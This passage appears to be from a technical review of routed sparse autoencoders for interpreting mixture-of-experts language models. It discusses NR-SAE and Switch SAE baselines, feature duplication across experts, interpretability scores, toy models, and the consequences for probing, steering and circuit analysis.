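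Bistras and Johnson point out this confound but haven't measured its size. One test that would take little compute is to project each rank bank's reconstruction onto the subspace of the expert that ran. The true output already lies in that subspace, so the projection can only reduce the error. If it closed most of the gap, the router would mainly be supplying the subspace, and any remaining gap would need another explanation.

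Another missing baseline would use the neurons themselves. An expert's output is a sum of 704 terms, one per neuron, and a researcher could keep the four largest without any training. The comparison wouldn't be perfectly matched, because this baseline chooses from 704 neurons instead of 512 latents and can use negative values. The layer's routed experts have 90,112 neurons in total, so NR-SAE's dictionary is smaller than the set of units it is meant to explain.

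Two other studies suggest that this baseline could do well. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tried to identify 58 concepts from individual neurons in 12 language models. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in ordinary MLPs, but the test was easier for experts because it used only tokens that the router had sent to them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder latents closely copy individual neurons. When they trained an unrouted transcoder on a mixture-of-experts layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 15.8% of its latents were such copies, but these copies covered only 25.6% of the layer's neurons.

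NR-SAE also omits Gemma's shared expert, which processes every token and is separate from the 128 routed experts. The shared expert has 2,112 neurons, three times as many as a routed expert, according to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how neurons in this model influenced its predictions on 23 short prompts. They found that the routed experts together had no more than about half of the influence in most layers, but they warn that a flaw in the tracing method could have produced this result. If the result is correct, even a perfect NR-SAE would leave about half or more of the effect of most layers unexplained.

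In the same experiment, one or two experts accounted for most of the routed influence, so NR-SAE's fixed limit of four latents per expert may be inefficient. The Scale SAE of Xu and colleagues ranks the latents of all selected experts together and keeps those with the highest scores. NR-SAE could use a similar rule if it multiplied the scores by the router weights before comparing them.

### Less scoring but slower training

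Scoring takes about 11.5 million multiplications per token in NR-SAE and 185 million in the wide rank bank. Yet NR-SAE took 1.10 to 1.12 times as much chip time to train as an autoencoder, and 1.10 to 1.16 times as much as a transcoder.

Bistras and Johnson didn't finish profiling the code. They suspect sorting outputs by expert, the small matrix multiplications and the optimiser, all common sources of overhead in routed code. The optimiser can explain why NR-SAE wasn't much faster but not why it was slower, since both designs have the same number of weights to update. Sorting and the small multiplications are therefore likelier causes of the slowdown. A purpose-written GPU or TPU routine might recover some of the saving, but nobody has shown that yet.

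### What the experiment leaves open

Bistras and Johnson studied one layer, one text collection and one sparsity level. They did not measure loss recovered or test whether people can interpret the latents. They also didn't train a Switch SAE-style router to choose among the same 128 banks. Without that control, the results can't show whether the language model's router chooses better than a learned one or only uses less compute.

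Two details of the procedure could favour NR-SAE. Bistras and Johnson used the evaluation texts while developing the rule for selecting latents. They also carried over the NR-SAE runs from an earlier experiment and knew those results before training the controls. Repeating all the runs together and evaluating them on new text would remove both problems.

### What language-model routers respond to

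The router's choice of experts probably carries useful information. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that picking Gemma's experts at random raised its perplexity by 2,436%, while keeping the router's chosen experts but weighting them equally raised it by only 34%.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) explains how a router comes to reflect what its experts compute. When a token goes to an expert, training adjusts both the router's vector for that expert and the expert's own input weights along the direction of that token's activation, so both build up a record of the same tokens. In three large models, experts responded more strongly to tokens that the router scored higher for them. The usual balancing loss weakens this link because it adjusts every expert's router vector on every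 token. When two otherwise identical models were compared, the router vectors were nearly three times as similar to one another in the model trained with this loss. Reusing a router may therefore work less well in such models.

The evidence suggests that experts do not each handle a single subject, such as medicine or law. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used the latents of ordinary SAEs to predict which experts a router would select. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions scored 0.74 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 0.73 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.56 and 0.30 for predictions from the token alone. They then sorted the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 latents that best predicted an expert fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one if the expert handled a single subject and about 17 if the latents were chosen at random.

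One expert, for example, responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues argue that unrelated features can share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together. If so, a token should seldom need many latents from the same bank, which would suit NR-SAE's limit of four. It would also mean a researcher can't label a whole bank with one subject.

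Experts look more coherent in *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines their outputs instead of what the router responds to. Zhuo and colleagues trained SAEs with about a million latents on the summed expert outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the output is a weighted sum, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to a latent's score. Of the latents driven mainly by one expert, 87% concerned Java development, and for another expert, 79% concerned front-end web code. These were selected examples, and a third expert combined algorithms with physical fitness. Both studies still describe specialisation much finer than "code" or "medicine".

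In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) are more sceptical that people can interpret these patterns. A router is a linear map, so it sends similar activations to similar experts whether or not the resulting groups make sense to a person. They found that texts on unrelated subjects could use nearly the same experts in deeper layers. This matters little for reconstruction, since NR-SAE needs the router to group activations consistently, even if people can't interpret the groups.

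Bistras and Johnson haven't measured duplication, but the Qwen results also give a hint about it. In each layer, 57 to 62% of latents had exactly one expert that supplied at least a fifth of their activity, and most pairs of experts had almost no such latents in common. That suggests few features would need a copy in many banks. But an SAE with a million latents may already have split a common feature into separate latents for different experts, which would hide the duplication. Another 4 to 14% of latents had no main expert. Many experts contribute to these, so they are the most likely to need copies.

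## Whether routing changes which features are learned

A routed SAE could reconstruct activations well and still be a poor tool for studying a language model. Its latents might be harder to interpret than a dense SAE's, represent different features, or stay off when their feature is present. Researchers have scored the interpretability of routed latents, but there is much less evidence on the other two possibilities.

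### Interpretability scores

Detection scoring measures how well a short explanation predicts when a latent is active. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes the explanation. A language model judge then uses the explanation to predict which passages in a new set activate the latent. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, guessing scores about 0.5. Paulo and Belrose (2025) used 100 of each in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, and the latents of a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents scored 0.72 on average.

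Mudide and colleagues ran a detection test on 1,000 random latents. In the FLOP-matched setting, Switch SAE latents scored about as well as those of a TopK SAE. In the width-matched setting, the judge was better at recognising passages that activate a Switch latent, but it also accepted more passages that don't. Mudide and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards frequent features.

Duplication could explain the results in both settings. In the earlier made-up example, 100 common features each need a latent in every expert. Each copy counts separately in a random sample of latents, so common features make up much of the sample when experts are narrow.

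| SAE | Latents in total | Latents for the 100 common features | Expected number in a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 24,576 | 100 | 4 |
| Switch, 8 experts, FLOP-matched | 196,608 | 800 | 4 |
| Switch, 16 experts, width-matched | 24,576 | 1,600 | 65 |
| Switch, 128 experts, width-matched | 24,576 | 12,800 | 521 |

The FLOP-matched sample looks just like the TopK sample because each expert is as large as the whole TopK SAE. So the bias toward frequent features may arise only because a Switch SAE stores them many times, not because it is more likely to learn them.

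Routing can also cause false alarms when the explanation is correct. Suppose a feature occurs in half of all passages, once in each, and has one copy in each of 16 experts. Any single copy is active in about 3% of passages. Of the remaining passages, 48% contain the feature but activate a different copy. A judge with the correct explanation would accept these passages, and the test would count each one as a false alarm. For a feature that occurs in 1% of passages, the same effect adds less than one percentage point to the false alarm rate. Checking whether another copy was active at each false alarm would show how many come from routing.

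Xu and colleagues argue that duplication makes individual latents less coherent, and give the example of a latent that responds to both "travel" and "boxer". This is plausible, since duplicates leave fewer latents for other features, but the paper doesn't report how common such mixed latents are.

SAEs can get high detection scores even when the language model they are trained on has learned nothing about language. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. A high score shows that a judge can predict when a latent is active, but not that the latent represents something the language model uses or that a dense SAE would have learned it.

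### Encoder vectors cluster by expert

Mudide and colleagues found that the encoder vectors of a Switch SAE cluster by expert, while its decoder vectors do not. Each feature's encoder and decoder vectors start out parallel, so this difference must develop during training.

One likely reason is that copies of a latent write the same direction but have to detect their feature among different activations.

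The training equations suggest a less interesting reason, though this is an inference that Mudide's group did not test. Latent j's score is $e_j \cdot v$, where $e_j$ is its encoder vector and v is the shifted activation, so the gradient for $e_j$ is always a multiple of v. An expert receives activations from one region of the space, so its encoder vectors tend to pick up what those activations have in common. The gradient for a decoder vector is instead a multiple of the reconstruction error, from which the expert has already removed much of the common part.

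A component that all of an expert's encoder vectors share doesn't affect which latents TopK keeps, because it raises or lowers every score by the same amount. So the clusters could appear even if the experts detected their features in much the same way. Subtracting each expert's average encoder vector before looking for clusters would test this.

An encoder vector in a Switch SAE is trained only on activations routed to its expert, so it is not a general-purpose detector. It may fire on activations routed to other experts even when its feature is absent.

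### Comparing a routed dictionary with a dense one

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a latent-by-latent comparison of a Switch SAE and a dense SAE. A commenter on the original forum post suggested representational similarity analysis, which checks whether inputs with similar codes in one SAE also have similar codes in the other. The result would be hard to interpret for a Switch SAE, because inputs that go to different experts never share a latent.

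Comparing the features of routed and dense SAEs requires a baseline, because two dense SAEs that start from different random weights also differ in the features they learn. Published figures for the size of that difference vary a good deal.

| | Paulo and Belrose, smaller model | Paulo and Belrose, larger model | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia 160M | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
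| Site | MLP | MLP | Residual stream, layer 7 |
| Latents | 32,768 | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Similarity of at least 0.7 required for | Encoder and decoder vectors | Encoder and decoder vectors | Decoder vectors |
| Average share of latents with a match | 42% | 30% | About 75% |

If 70% of a dense SAE's latents had a match in a Switch SAE on GPT-2, and 75% had a match in a second dense SAE, routing would account for about 5 of the 30 percentage points left unmatched in the Switch SAE. The other 25 would be unmatched even without routing.

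Paulo and Belrose pair the latents one to one to maximise the average similarity of the pairs. They count a pair as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both produce it. This rule would exaggerate the effect of routing in a Switch SAE. If 16 experts each had a copy of a dense SAE's latent, only one copy could be paired with it, and even that pair might not count as shared because the encoder vectors might be matched differently.

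A better test would compare decoder vectors and let several latents match the same one, as Gerasimov and colleagues do. It should search the Switch SAE for each dense latent to find what routing leaves out, and search the dense SAE for each Switch latent to find what routing adds. The baseline should come from the same model and site and use the same k. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the share of latents that almost never reappeared from 5% to 12%.

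A latent missing from a Switch SAE is much stronger evidence that routing changes what is learned if ordinary SAEs learn that latent whatever their starting weights. Gerasimov's group trained 96 SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. About 52% of the latents, or roughly 8,550, were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. If a Switch SAE lacked many of the stable latents, routing would be the likely cause.

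An unstable latent, by contrast, may be just one of several ways to describe the same thing. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different SAEs span much the same subspace, though their individual vectors differ. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs consistently recovered the other 80, but a latent for a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A routed SAE could learn different directions in such a plane without missing anything.

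FLOP-matched Switch SAEs will probably be less reproducible across seeds than dense SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between features learned from different seeds falls as dictionaries get wider and rises with longer training. A FLOP-matched Switch SAE is wider than its dense counterpart, and its average latent learns from fewer examples. Comparing two Switch SAEs trained with different seeds would separate this instability from any consistent effect of routing.

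### What toy models predict

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* trained tiny networks to compress known features and then recover them. One dense network had to compress 20 features into six internal dimensions. A routed version divided the six dimensions among three experts. The dense network represented about 10 features and the routed one about 8, but features in different experts couldn't interfere with each other because each input used only one expert.

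With one active expert per input, each expert receives a convex cone of inputs, so any mixture of two inputs from the cone, at any scale, is also in it. A cone need not correspond to a feature. In one experiment with two features, three experts and one dimension per expert, the result depended on the starting weights. The worst of three networks sent every input to one expert and had an error of 0.08. The best had an error of 0.025 and used one expert when only feature 1 was present, another when only feature 2 was present, and the third when both were present.

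That network divided its inputs by combination of features, so both features appeared in two experts. The toy-model paper also describes a theoretical routed network that avoids interference completely by having an expert for every combination. With 20 features and two present at a time, this takes 190 experts, and each feature appears in 19 of them. By this logic, removing interference requires duplicating features, so duplication is not a training failure.

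Starting weights also influenced which features an expert represented cleanly. When each router row initially pointed at one feature, each expert represented only that feature. When each expert started with five random features, it cleanly represented only the most important ones. Two Switch SAEs with different router seeds might also divide the features differently, which is another reason to compare several seeds.

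These predictions may not transfer to SAEs. The toy experts have fewer dimensions than features, while an SAE expert usually has more latents than the activation has dimensions. The toy features also occur independently, unlike features in text. The cones carry over because they follow from the form of the router, though in a Switch SAE they start at the router's offset instead of zero.

### Whether more latents mean more features

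Even without duplicates, a Switch SAE with eight times as many latents as a dense SAE might not represent eight times as many features. Some features are continuous, such as hue, which varies around a circle. An SAE can represent the circle with a few latents that span its plane, or tile it with many latents that each cover a short arc. Adding latents to the tiling reduces the error but doesn't add a feature.

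*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this as a choice of how many latents to spend on each feature. Let the i-th most common feature occur with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and let n latents reduce its error to $n^{-b}$. For a dictionary of M latents, the lowest total error comes from giving feature i

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+a)/(1+b)}$$

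latents. If b is larger than a, the number of features grows in proportion to M. If b is smaller, common features keep absorbing a large share of the new latents, and the number of features grows only as

$$M^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

In a simulation with a = 0.5, a single continuous feature caused so much waste that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Nobody knows a or b for a real language model. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the measured b was about 0.05. A speculative estimate of a, based on how quickly language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34. With these numbers, a sparse autoencoder with eight times as many latents would learn between 5.1 and 7.7 times as many features.

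Another estimate of a comes from how often the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs are active. The fitted slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, from which the paper infers that a is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in its own formula the slope is −(1 + a), so a would be negative, and the number of features would grow as fast as the number of latents. Latent frequencies are also only a rough guide to feature frequencies.

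The best argument against severe tiling is that real features vary in strength. When the artificial data varied in strength as well as direction, adding latents stopped helping SAEs after about two per dimension. However, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and Rager, 2026) found that SAEs tend to mix the two strategies, with some latents spanning the whole subspace and others covering small regions. That makes a continuous feature hard to recognise from any one latent.

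Routing could leave the waste unchanged or make it worse. If the router divides a circle of hues into sectors, each expert needs tiles only for its own sector. If it sorts inputs by something unrelated to hue, every expert needs tiles for the whole circle.

A result in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) suggests that neither has to happen. The result applies to groups of latents with a gate that activates only the group with the strongest response. If a group has enough dimensions, the best solution for a multi-dimensional feature keeps the whole feature in one group. However, this gate treats opposite points on a circle alike, while a Switch SAE's linear router pushes them towards different experts. The proof also covers only one feature at a time. In activations from text, the other features present affect the route, and the balancing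 loss discourages sending every occurrence of a common feature to the same expert.

### Features that cannot be active together

A commenter on the forum post gave the example of two unrelated features, "I'm inside a parenthetical" and "I'm attempting a coup". A dense SAE can activate the latents for both if both are in the top k, but a Switch SAE can activate only one of them if they are in different experts.

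Suppose expert A's logit equals the strength of the parenthetical feature and expert B's logit equals the strength of the coup feature. If the strengths are 5 and 4, the router sends the activation to A, and the coup latent is off even though its feature is strongly present. If the coup feature rises to 6, the activation goes to B, and the parenthetical latent turns off even though its feature's strength is still 5.

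When a feature is strong enough, the router sends any activation containing it to the expert whose router row best matches the feature's direction. When the feature is weak, the rest of the text determines which expert is chosen. A latent that only one expert has could therefore detect strong occurrences of the feature and miss weak ones, which would be a problem for anyone using it as a warning sign.

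Among 1,000 experts from toy networks with 100 features and 10 experts each, 387 represented exactly one feature cleanly. These experts received 67% of the inputs in which their feature appeared alone, but only 18% of those in which it appeared with others. The figure for text could be very different, but text inputs also usually contain several features.

The commenter expected each expert to learn its own slightly specialised versions of important features. Expert A might have a latent for "words relevant to coups", which would be enough to detect the plot. Mudide agreed the concern was valid and described the work as a proof of concept. Having a version in each expert would solve the problem for common features, but a feature as rare as an attempted coup may not get a copy in every expert. Activating several experts at once, as Scale SAE does, would also help if the router chose both A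 and B.

### Probing, steering and circuits

Mudide and colleagues did not test steering or circuit discovery, and Bistras and Johnson haven't run causal tests of their routed dictionaries either. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published probing, steering or circuit study of an SAE with one active expert. The likely problems follow from the architecture, but nobody has measured how serious they are.

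A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the latents. If a feature has one copy in each of 16 experts and its occurrences divide evenly among them, a probe that uses a single latent can find only a sixteenth of the occurrences. A probe that uses all 16 copies could find the rest, but a researcher would need examples from every expert to identify the copies. A probe trained only on news articles might learn the copies that are active on news and then fail on computer code. A latent's value of zero can mean either that the feature is absent or that its expert wasn't selected. Researchers who record the selected expert along with the latents would at least know when a latent had no chance to be active.

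Steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations. Strengthening a feature should be fairly easy, because a researcher can add a latent's decoder vector to any activation without using the router. Removing a feature is harder, because subtracting a latent's contribution works only where that latent is active. The researcher has to find every copy of the latent across the experts, and the feature remains in activations routed to experts without a copy. Steering can also send the edited activation to a different expert. All k active latents then change, so a researcher who checks with the same SAE may see dozens of side effects that aren't real.

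Circuit analysis traces how latents in one layer affect latents in a later layer. With 16 copies of a feature in each of two layers, one connection could appear as up to 256 different ones across a large set of prompts. Grouping latents with similar decoder vectors would remove much of this duplication. It would not help when the selected expert lacks a feature, because the feature then becomes part of the reconstruction error and no latent represents it. Gradient-based methods also miss any effect that works by changing the choice of expert, because they hold that choice fixed.

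A partial fix for monitoring is a small version of the always-active expert that would score a short list of important latents on every activation. The encoder vectors for these latents would probably need more training, on activations from all the experts, before anyone could trust them outside their original experts.
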